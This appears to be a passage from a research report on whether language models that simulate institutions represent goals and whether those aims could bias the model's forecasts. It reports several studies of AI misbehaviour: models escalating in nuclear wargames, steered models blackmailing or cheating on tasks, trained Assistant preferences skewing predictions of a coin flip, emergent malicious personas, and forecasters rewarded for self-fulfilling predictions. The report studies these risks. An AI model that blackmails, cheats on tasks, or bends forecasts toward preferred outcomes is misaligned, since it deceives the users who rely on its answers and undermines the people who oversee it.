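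Some of Gemini's madness came from the role, however. Payne quotes Gemini describing its "intuitive with bravado" style, a phrase taken from the premier's profile. Claude also wrote about its unpredictable reputation when it played the premier. Both models used the character from the prompt in their reasoning. But Gemini referred to unpredictability as a strategy more often, on 29 percent of turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2.

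GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most depending on whether a game had a deadline. In games without one, its highest action typically scored 175, and it lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline, its highest action typically scored 900, and it won six of eight. Its aims could have been the same in both, since a state that wants to avoid both defeat and nuclear war has good reason to wait while there is time and to take risks when defeat is near. But GPT-5.2 also held back in games where it wrote that its position was getting worse, and Payne suspects that its harmlessness training was the reason. If so, the Assistant's preferences were affecting what the president did, as they would with one of Marks and colleagues' unfaithful actors.

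Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. John F. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Three models played a leader much like him, with that history in their training data, and never made a similar concession. This is good evidence that the models were not accurately simulating the governments their roles were based on, whatever goals they were pursuing.

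The models' written reasoning looks like simulated goal pursuit, since they forecast the opponent's reply and use that forecast to weigh their options. Payne argues that this reasoning probably influenced their choices, because each model had to write its assessment before deciding. But a model could have settled on an action early and then written an assessment to justify it.

### Comparisons with people

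Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of students who had played four crisis simulations in American universities. Each group represented one country or organisation. The models received the same background material, but each had a single prompt to act as an analyst and decide for every actor. This is closer to forecasting than to role-play, and it means the study can't separate a model's view of China from its view of the world.

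In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second round, they matched the students only 16 to 33 percent of the time. Choosing at random from the three to six options on each menu would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so the models did little or no better than chance in that round. The students were not real governments, though, so the models may sometimes have been closer than the students to what the country would do.

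All six models gave stability and avoiding escalation as the main reason in about a third of their explanations, and they rarely gave rivalry as the reason. The actors they played included China, Russia, Taiwan and the United States, which one would expect to reason differently. The shared preference for stability suggests that the models were partly giving all the actors the same outlook.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied advisory groups, which are closer to a cabinet or a central bank's committee. It reproduced an earlier experiment in which people made foreign-policy judgments alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader who made the decision. A copy of GPT-4o played each participant, with a persona based on survey answers. Each experiment changed one detail, such as whether the scenario described lives saved or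 lives lost, and measured how much the decisions changed.

The simulated groups' decisions moved in the same direction as the human groups' in five of six comparisons. For instance, both were more willing to take risks when the choice was described in terms of lives lost. The exception was the comparison of how groups with a leader responded to a proposal from a friendly or a hostile source. In two of the three experiments, the simulated members agreed with one another more than people did.

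This success does not depend on simulating the right individuals. Zhu and colleagues checked whether traits such as age or ideology made people more or less sensitive to the change in wording. Of 108 combinations of trait and experiment, six showed a clear effect in people. The simulation reproduced none of these and showed eleven effects that people did not. GPT-4o seems to have learned how people in general respond to such wording, with the personas adding variety. GPT-4o played every member of every group, so we can't tell from this study whether another model would have run the same committee differently.

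Companies are simpler to specify than governments, because an experimenter can state their goal as profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms. Nobody told them to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. Two versions of the prompt asked for the highest long-run profit, but one added that undercutting a rival usually sells more, and prices were lower with that version. With the same model, firms and stated goal, one added remark changed behaviour that an observer might have attributed to the firm's aims.

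The role a model plays also affects how well it can pursue any goal. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulated experiments in operations management, found models more reliable in roles that respond directly to payoffs than in roles that interpret other players' signals. Some models could interpret the signals only in certain roles. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in earlier tests of business strategy, where leading models wrote coherent plans but adapted poorly to competitors. A simulated company may therefore miss its goal because the model can't work out how to reach it. An observer who infers goals from choices would then conclude that the company had a different goal.

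### Traits inside the network

A model's choices alone can't show whether anything in it pursues an institution's goals, so the next step is to look at the network's internal activity. At each token, this activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues searched this space for directions that correspond to character traits. For each trait, another model wrote pairs of instructions, one to display the trait and one to avoid it. The researchers recorded the activity of the model under study while it answered questions under each instruction, then subtracted the average activity for one kind of instruction from the average for the other to get the direction.

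The differences controlled behaviour. When the researchers added the direction for "evil" to the activity of an ordinary model, its answers became malicious. Adding the directions for flattery and for making things up produced those behaviours too. Fine-tuning often changes a model's character by accident. In two small open models, how far fine-tuning moved a model along one of these directions correlated with how much the matching trait changed, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

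In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar in a much larger model, GPT-4o. They studied versions that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow faults, such as insecure code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into many separate features, to see which features the training had strengthened. One of these responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained versions made them behave better. About 120 harmless training examples were enough to restore one such model.

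Work from 2026 suggests that models keep such information about whoever is speaking. *The Assistant Axis* compared internal activity across 275 roles and found that the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the ordinary Assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, from Anthropic, found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. Changing the strength of these representations changed how often the model blackmailed someone or cheated on tasks.

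These experiments show that a network can represent a character's traits and use them to produce its next words. A goal differs from a trait because it can call for opposite actions in different circumstances. A cruel character is cruel in most circumstances, so a single push in one direction may be enough to produce the behaviour. A central bank with an inflation target of 2 percent raises rates in some circumstances and cuts them in others, both to meet that target. The labels "hawk" and "dove", which accounted for much of the behaviour of Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee, are closer to traits.

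The closest result for organisations concerns political slant. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Evans and Schein asked three open models to write as various members of the US Congress, and trained probes to read each member's left–right position from the models' internal activity. Though trained only on politicians, the probes also estimated the slant of news outlets when the models wrote as those outlets. Changing the activity moved the text to the left or right. The models thus represent something about an organisation's outlook in the same form as a person's. But the experiment measured the slant of what the models wrote, and did not test whether they would predict different decisions by a newspaper's owners.

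### Plans inside the network

The best evidence that a network can look ahead comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero is a program whose network learned to predict the moves that a slower search through future positions would choose. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues showed that in some positions this network looks ahead, and does not rely only on the pattern matching usually attributed to AlphaGo's policy network. They used puzzles that Leela's network solves in one pass and a weaker network does not.

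They mainly used activation patching, which copies part of the activity from one run of a network into another. They altered each puzzle slightly so that the best move changed, then copied activity from the altered puzzle into the original, one square at a time. The network's choice of first move depended especially on the activity at the square where its second move would land, after the opponent's reply. A simple probe could also identify that second move from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy.

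Leela is a good precedent for the computational argument, because training a network to predict a planner's choices gave it part of the planner's method. But this is more likely to happen with chess than with most institutions, because chess positions are nearly always new, a single error can lose the game, and the search that Leela's network learned from is very strong. Learning to plan would help a network much less in predicting a ministry that follows last year's procedure.

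Language models can plan too, at least over a line of verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet. The line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word. The model ended its line with the inserted word in about 70 percent of the poems they tried, though they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

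In this case, the model chose a word in its own text as a goal, then found other words that would lead to it. This is planning in a modest sense, but neither the chess experiment nor the poems show a language model comparing an institution's options by how well they serve the institution's goal.

An experiment on a much simpler network shows what finding a goal might look like. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network trained to reach cheese in a maze. They found eleven parts of the network that track where the cheese is. By changing the activity in those parts, they could often send the network towards a place with no cheese. In this report's terms, they found a represented goal and changed the network's actions by changing that goal.

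### A test for an institution's goal

Nobody appears to have run the corresponding experiment on a simulated institution. It would need an open model, so that researchers could examine its internal activity, and invented central banks, so that the model couldn't rely on what it had read about real ones.

The first step is to locate the goal. Experimenters would write documents for several hundred invented banks whose inflation targets range from 1 to 5 percent. No document would state the target, but the bank's past decisions and complaints would imply it. Experimenters would then test whether a probe can read the target from the model's activity just before the model predicts the bank's next decision. The probe should also work for banks described in a different style, and it should not merely detect current inflation or how stern the bank sounds.

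The second step is to change the target in the model's activity from 2 to 4 percent without changing the text. If inflation is 3 percent, the model should now predict a cut in interest rates instead of a rise. But a general leaning towards low rates would have the same effect. To tell the two apart, the experimenters would repeat the test with a text that says higher interest rates increase inflation.

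| What a rate rise does to inflation | Prediction before the change | After, if the variable is a goal | After, if it is a leaning towards low rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | Rise | Cut | Cut |
| Increases it | Cut | Rise | Cut |

In the second world, a central bank should raise rates if inflation is 3 percent and its target is 4 percent. If the model predicts this after the experimenters alter the bank's goal, it is combining the new goal with what it has read about the effects of rate changes. As a control, the experimenters would make equally large changes in random directions, which should not produce the same pattern.

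A model could still pass by using a formula that takes the bank's goal and the effect of a rate rise as inputs. Passing would then show that the model represents a goal, but not that it simulates pursuing one. The third step is to look for the options. If the model compares them, its activity should contain one estimate of inflation after a rise and another after a cut. The experimenters could swap these estimates while leaving the goal unchanged, much as Jenner and colleagues copied activity between chess positions. If the prediction flipped, the model would be choosing between outcomes. This step would work best with a decision in which the right first move depends on a later one, since a short formula is least likely to give the right answer there.

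A model that reasons in writing may make the comparison in its text, so experimenters should also edit the text, for example by changing a sentence that forecasts the effect of a rate rise, and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the written plan probably didn't produce the decision. Payne's setup would suit this test well because it separates assessment, forecast and decision, so an experimenter could alter the forecast before the model chooses an action.

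The same method could show whether the goal belongs to the bank or to its members. In the three-member committee from the discursive dilemma, only member A accepts both P and Q. Experimenters could change the model's activity so that it represents C, who accepts only Q, as accepting P as well. If the bank votes on the conclusion, the model's prediction should switch from no change to a rise, because two members would now support a rise. If the bank votes on each claim separately, the model should predict a rise both before and after the change. A model that represents only what "the bank" wants could not produce this difference.

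Finally, the experimenters could ask the altered model a question that doesn't depend on the bank's target, such as what inflation was last year according to the figures in the text. If the model's answer moved towards 4 percent, the bank's goal would be affecting more than the model's forecast of what the bank will do.

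## Whether a simulated institution could steer the predictor's outputs

Suppose a model has been playing a finance ministry, and a user then asks how large the country's reserves really are. What the ministry wants people to believe should affect the answer only as far as it is evidence about the reserves, but it could have more influence in several ways. The ministry's aims could affect text that the model writes outside the role. The simulated ministry's statements could stay in the context and affect what the model writes next. Publishing a forecast could make it true, so the choice of which forecast to publish would depend on something other than accuracy. The real ministry could also have written much of the model's training text. The evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others.

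### Leakage into other speakers' text

The best evidence of leakage concerns the Assistant, not an institution. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model must do. If the coin lands heads, the model must calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, the model must write a program that calculates how much poison to release into a city's water supply to do the most harm. The message stops just before the user reports the result.

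The next word in the user's message is the result of a fair coin flip, so a good predictor would give heads and tails about the same probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the message, which paired five tasks that Claude likes with five that it dislikes and swapped which side of the coin went with which task. The base model, before Anthropic's post-training, usually stayed near 50 percent.

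Other models show the same bias. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, ran 400 such messages on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. About 83 percent of the probability that Qwen 2.5 14B gave to the two outcomes went to the one that led to the harmless task, compared with only 54 percent for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The bias was near zero in almost all the base models. Across six post-trained models, the more the Assistant disliked a harmful task, the more that task tended to bias the predicted coin flip, with a correlation of 0.62.

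The bias seems to follow the Assistant's character rather than anything post-training taught the models about users. Nguyen points out that safety training contains many harmful requests, so a model that learned what users want from those requests should expect the harmful task more often. Further training on reckless financial advice, which makes the Assistant broadly malicious, reversed the bias in Llama 3.1 8B and shrank it in two larger Qwen models, even though the users in that training data made only ordinary requests.

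Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. Alternatively, the network as a whole may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict worlds in which the Assistant gets what it wants. We can't tell from the coin flips which explanation is right. Under all three, a trained preference has made a forecast less accurate on a question unrelated to the Assistant's own words.

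Developers gave the Assistant its preferences by changing the network's internal numbers, so those preferences are present in every conversation. By contrast, simulating a ministry doesn't change the network, and the ministry's aims are active only while the context calls for them. Base models can simulate a vast range of characters and still treat the coin as fair, which is mildly reassuring. But their prompts didn't first establish a character with strong views about the two tasks, so these results don't show whether such a character's aims would affect the prediction of the coin flip. Nguyen also leaves open whether the bias would persist if the coin flip and the tasks concerned other people.

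An institutional version of the experiment could use a court case. The context would start with several pages of a finance ministry's internal papers about a lawsuit it badly wants to win. A court press release would follow, announcing that an independent clerk has drawn lots between two judges, one of whom usually sides with the government. The text would stop before naming the chosen judge. Since the ministry can't influence the draw, the model should give each judge a 50 percent chance. If it gave the friendly judge 65 percent, but only 35 percent when the experimenters rewrote the papers so that the ministry wanted the other judge, the ministry's aims would be steering the forecast. The experimenters would also need a version in which an outsider describes the same lawsuit, because stories tend to go well for whoever they are about.

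The Assistant's preferences might also underlie every character the model plays, including the ministry. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested this with probes that use the model's internal activity to estimate how much a character likes various tasks. The researchers trained each probe on one character and applied it to another. If the Assistant's preferences underlay every character, the probes should have detected them. In 28 of 30 pairings, their estimates were instead closer to the preferences of the character they had been trained on. A simulated ministry therefore need not share the Assistant's preferences, though the test didn't measure whether those preferences affect the ministry's text.

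### Statements that stay in the context

Whatever a language model writes while playing an institution stays in its context, which gives the institution a simple way to affect later answers.

Suppose a model assigns a 50 percent probability to a country's reserves being adequate. It also predicts that the finance ministry would call them adequate 90 percent of the time if they were, and 60 percent of the time if they weren't. If a user pastes in a real statement from the ministry saying that reserves are adequate, the probability should rise to 60 percent. If the model generated the statement while simulating the ministry, the probability should stay at 50 percent, because the statement provides no new evidence about the reserves. But the statement may look the same in both cases, and training on real documents leads a model to treat earlier text as something that somebody really wrote.

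This mistake doesn't always cause a bias overall. If the model's simulated ministry is as candid as the real one, it will admit to a shortage in 25 percent of conversations. A model that took the ministry's statements as evidence would give a 20 percent chance that reserves are adequate after an admission, and a 60 percent chance after a reassurance. Over many conversations, these estimates average out to 50 percent. But if the user tells the model to defend the official line, every conversation contains the reassurance and every estimate is 60 percent.

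If the model simulates the ministry's pursuit of its goals, the effect could be larger. A ministry that chooses its words to convince investors will write a more convincing statement, and the model conditions its later answers on that statement. The simulated ministry wouldn't have to know that it was inside a model, or try to influence anyone except investors. But a persuasive press release from the real ministry would have the same effect.

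Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, tested how text from real institutions affects language models' answers. They collected articles from state media, meaning news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. They gave relevant articles to four models and then asked them, in the languages of the countries concerned, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Giving the models a country's state media moved their answers towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners, made the answers differ more between languages than articles in the country's own language did.

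Li and colleagues also found that giving the models state media lowered their agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while giving them Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. This comparison favors Wikipedia, because the answers were also scored against it. More usefully, when the models read articles from all the countries claiming a territory, their answers became more consistent across languages. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and newer ones may be better at discounting a biased source.

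This is good evidence that an institution's words can shift a model's answers about the world, but weaker evidence that a simulated institution's words can, because real governments were behind all the articles. A model may partly discount lines it wrote in character. Sturgeon and colleagues found that telling a model to play a historical figure changed what it said much more than what it represented as true. A user can also avoid most of the problem by asking for the model's own estimate in a new conversation.

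Scientist AI would have stronger protection. Bengio and colleagues require that the Predictor keep no memory from one question to the next, and that it treat its own released answers as actions that can affect later events but are not evidence about earlier ones. If the system had announced that reserves were adequate, its estimate of last month's reserves would stay at 50 percent. But their safety argument does not cover attacks in which someone hides instructions in text that the system reads.

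### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the predicted event. Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts whether a government will impose capital controls, which stop people from moving money abroad. If the published chance is below 40 percent, savers stay calm and the true chance is 10 percent. If it is 40 percent or more, savers rush to get their money out, and the true chance rises to 90 percent.

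| Published chance of controls | True chance after publication | Is the forecast accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 30% | 10% | No |
| 50% | 90% | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |

Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are both accurate, and both have an average loss of about 0.33 by the measure that developers use to train language models. Accuracy is therefore no basis for choosing between them, although one leads to calm and the other to a crisis.

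A simulated finance ministry could influence which forecast the model settles on without making the forecast less accurate. Suppose the model starts with a rough guess, works out what would happen if that guess were public, and revises the number until it stops changing. If it starts at 5 percent, because it has just reproduced the ministry's reassurances, it ends at 10 percent. If it starts at 45 percent, because it has just simulated a worried newspaper, it ends at 90 percent. In the first case, the ministry would get the forecast it wanted, and nobody could detect its influence by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

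*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasters that are rewarded for how well their published forecasts score. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and 10, 60 or 90 percent would each be accurate once published. A forecaster that minimizes its average loss would avoid 60 percent, where the loss is 0.67, because near-certain events are easier to predict. It would therefore have an incentive to favor some futures over others, even though accuracy was the only goal it was given.

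Such a reward can make an inaccurate forecast the best choice. Suppose that each extra percentage point in the published chance of a bank run adds half a point to the true chance, and that 60 percent is the only forecast that matches the true chance once published. A common rule scores a forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run). Lower scores are better. Publishing 60 percent gives an average score of 0.24. Publishing 100 percent raises the true chance to only 80 percent, but gives a better average score of 0.20.

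Oesterheld and colleagues prove that special scoring rules can make such errors as small as developers like for yes-or-no questions, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. When several forecasts would be accurate, even these rules favour either the highest or the lowest. No scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small for questions with three or more possible outcomes. A safer approach is to adjust the forecast repeatedly to match the outcome, treating the outcome as fixed during each adjustment. This leads to an accurate forecast without rewarding the forecaster for its influence, but the starting forecast can affect which accurate forecast it reaches.

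Ordinary training on existing documents works in this safer way, and consequence-invariance would keep it so for Scientist AI. That still leaves the choice between 10 and 90 percent open, and LawZero's answer is to take it away from the Predictor. The system's code asks a series of questions of the form "If the system published q, what would the chance of capital controls be?" Each question has a single correct answer. The code then looks for a forecast that satisfies

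q = Q(controls | context, do(published forecast = q)),

where "do" means that the code sets the forecast from outside, so the number it sets is not evidence about the economy. In the example it finds 10 and 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that the code should choose between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safer one. If the chance of controls would be 10 percent with no forecast at all, publishing 90 percent would raise the log-odds by 4.4, and the guardrail would block it.

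This works if the Predictor answers every question correctly and everyone agrees that capital controls are the worse outcome. Otherwise, whoever writes the rule decides whether savers panic. A finance ministry that ran the system could program it to select whichever accurate forecast keeps money in the country. The real ministry would then have the influence that the design denies to a simulated one, although an auditor could at least read the instruction, unlike a bias hidden in a network.

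Errors in the Predictor's answers are harder to deal with. Suppose a bias towards the ministry makes the Predictor give a 10 percent chance of controls whatever the system publishes. The code would identify 10 percent as the only accurate forecast and publish it. The forecast would prove accurate, and the auditor would never learn that there had been a choice. Nobody would discover the error by experience, because nobody would see the effect of publishing a forecast of 90 percent.

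Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. The Predictor could learn from these results that forecasts have effects, but it would learn little about how nervous a particular country's savers are.

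Sometimes any forecast the system could publish would be wrong. Suppose that a forecast of 40 percent or more alarms the government into borrowing abroad, which cuts the chance of controls to 10 percent, while a lower forecast lets the problem grow until the chance is 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues would let the code publish the number with the smallest error, which is 40 percent, although the true chance would then be 10 percent. The system could also publish nothing, but here that might let the crisis happen.

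The case for this route is mathematical so far. Published forecasts can affect events, but these studies contain no example of a language model choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts to suit an institution it was simulating.

### Institutions that write the training data

Real institutions influence language models much more simply, through the text the models are trained on. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents, which is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

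Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time when asked about Chinese politics in Chinese. Commercial models answer more favourably in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if their developers had trained them on similar text. Nine people compared these models' answers about China's leaders and institutions without knowing the original language of each, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons.

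The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, models answering in the local language were more favourable to governments that allow less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and another possible explanation is that people who live under such governments praise them out of fear or conviction. The Llama 2 experiment is better evidence of cause, although it used one old model. The team has since repeated its audits on current models and found similar patterns.

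State media make up a small share of English training text, between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of the web pages that Li and colleagues examined. The share is much larger in some other languages, at 17.8 percent of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. These figures include independent public broadcasters as well as outlets whose content governments control. But among the English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent outlets stopped letting automated programs collect their pages, which means governments can gain influence over models without publishing more.

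Officials can influence a model's outputs through its training data without the model simulating an agent. If 80 of every 100 training documents call a government's policy a success, a program that only copies the frequencies of phrases will call it a success about 80 percent of the time. The officials did their planning before training began, and the model could reproduce the results without representing what they wanted. This influence therefore isn't steering in the sense defined earlier, which requires a simulated institution's aims to change the output.

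Contextualization, which records who said what, should help against this kind of influence. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model might start repeating the claims, while Scientist AI would only learn more about the people making them. The same should hold for state media, such as Russian outlets that have written that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian ones that have written that Russia annexed it.

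But the Predictor also has to account for which sources are independent. Suppose an outlet is twice as likely to report that a country's reserves are adequate if they are as if they aren't. Starting from even odds, ten independent reports would make the odds 1,024 to 1 that reserves are adequate. If all ten outlets were repeating one ministry's press release, the odds should be only 2 to 1. The Predictor can't tell from the outlets' names whether they share a source. It could infer this from similar wording, or developers could add information about who owns and controls each outlet, as Li and colleagues did using State Media Monitor, a public database.

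Things that nobody said are harder to correct for. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a multilingual model filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. They argue that Russian law suppresses statements that contradict the official line, so what remains online doesn't reflect what Russians as a whole think. Recording where each text came from can't restore the missing statements. A Predictor with information about the censorship could treat critics' silence as uninformative, since critics would be silent whether or not the government was right. It could do this for Russia, where others have documented the censorship, but would have more trouble with a government whose censorship nobody had described.

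A developer who filters out official propaganda gets a model that is less likely to repeat the official line but probably worse at forecasting it. Although propaganda is unreliable about the state of a war or an economy, it is a good guide to what a government wants people to believe and how it will justify its next decision. Contextualization has the advantage of keeping this information.

Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the training data to produce a particular effect once the system is in use. They think such selection would be hard, especially with contextualized data, but leave these attacks outside their analysis. Their safety bound does not protect against them, because a Predictor that perfectly reproduces a government's slant has no error under that bound.

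### What training would have to reward

A predictor could be open to all these influences and still have no goal of its own. It would acquire one only if it started comparing its possible answers by their effects and training favoured doing so.

The capital-controls example shows how little reward this might take. Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are equally accurate, so a reward for accuracy alone doesn't favour either. Suppose a finance ministry fine-tunes the forecaster and adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever the country avoids controls. Publishing 10 percent earns an average bonus of 0.09, and publishing 90 percent earns 0.01. The difference is small, but the accuracy reward doesn't offset it, so with enough training the forecaster would nearly always publish 10 percent. Choosing between versions of the forecaster by their effect on markets, which consequence-invariance forbids, would have much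 the same result.

So far the forecaster might have learned only a habit of publishing low forecasts. Kenton and colleagues' causal test would count it as having a goal only if it changed its forecasts when their effects changed. Training would favour a goal over a habit if the habit sometimes failed. Suppose that in some countries a low forecast keeps savers calm, while in others only an alarming forecast persuades the government to arrange a loan in time. A forecaster that worked out the effect of each possible answer could earn the bonus in every country, while one that always published low forecasts would miss it wherever a loan was needed.

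The more varied the cases, the more training would favour working out the effects of the predictor's answers over learning a separate habit for each kind of country. The argument from compression therefore also applies to the predictor's own answers. As with the forecaster fine-tuned to please ministers, already being able to simulate goal pursuit would make such a goal easier to learn, but it wouldn't create a reward for learning it.

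Whether a preference spreads beyond the Assistant's own lines may depend on the kind of training. Nguyen tested two versions of the open model OLMo at successive stages of post-training. In one, the coin-flip bias appeared when developers trained the model to prefer some chat replies to others. In the other, developers used the corresponding stage to train the model on comparisons of good and bad reasoning about problems, and the bias never appeared. This suggests that rewarding a character's conduct matters more than post-training in general, although two versions of one model are a small sample.

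A character can also pick up preferences without any reward for consequences. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories that never stated whether a helper liked or disliked spreadsheet work, but implied it through the helper's body language. When asked to choose between tasks, the Assistant chose such work with a probability of 61 percent after the stories in which the helper liked it, and 32 percent after those in which the helper disliked it. A finance ministry that trained its own assistant on the memoirs and internal papers of loyal officials might likewise give the Assistant some of the ministry's preferences without intending to.

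Those preferences would belong to a trained character, like the Assistant's preference for dice problems over poisoning a city. If they leaked in the same way, the model's economic forecasts would lean towards the outcomes the ministry preferred, even when the user hadn't asked it to play the ministry. This seems to be the easiest way to bias a predictor towards an institution's aims by accident, because it requires neither a predictor with its own goals nor a reward for influencing the world.
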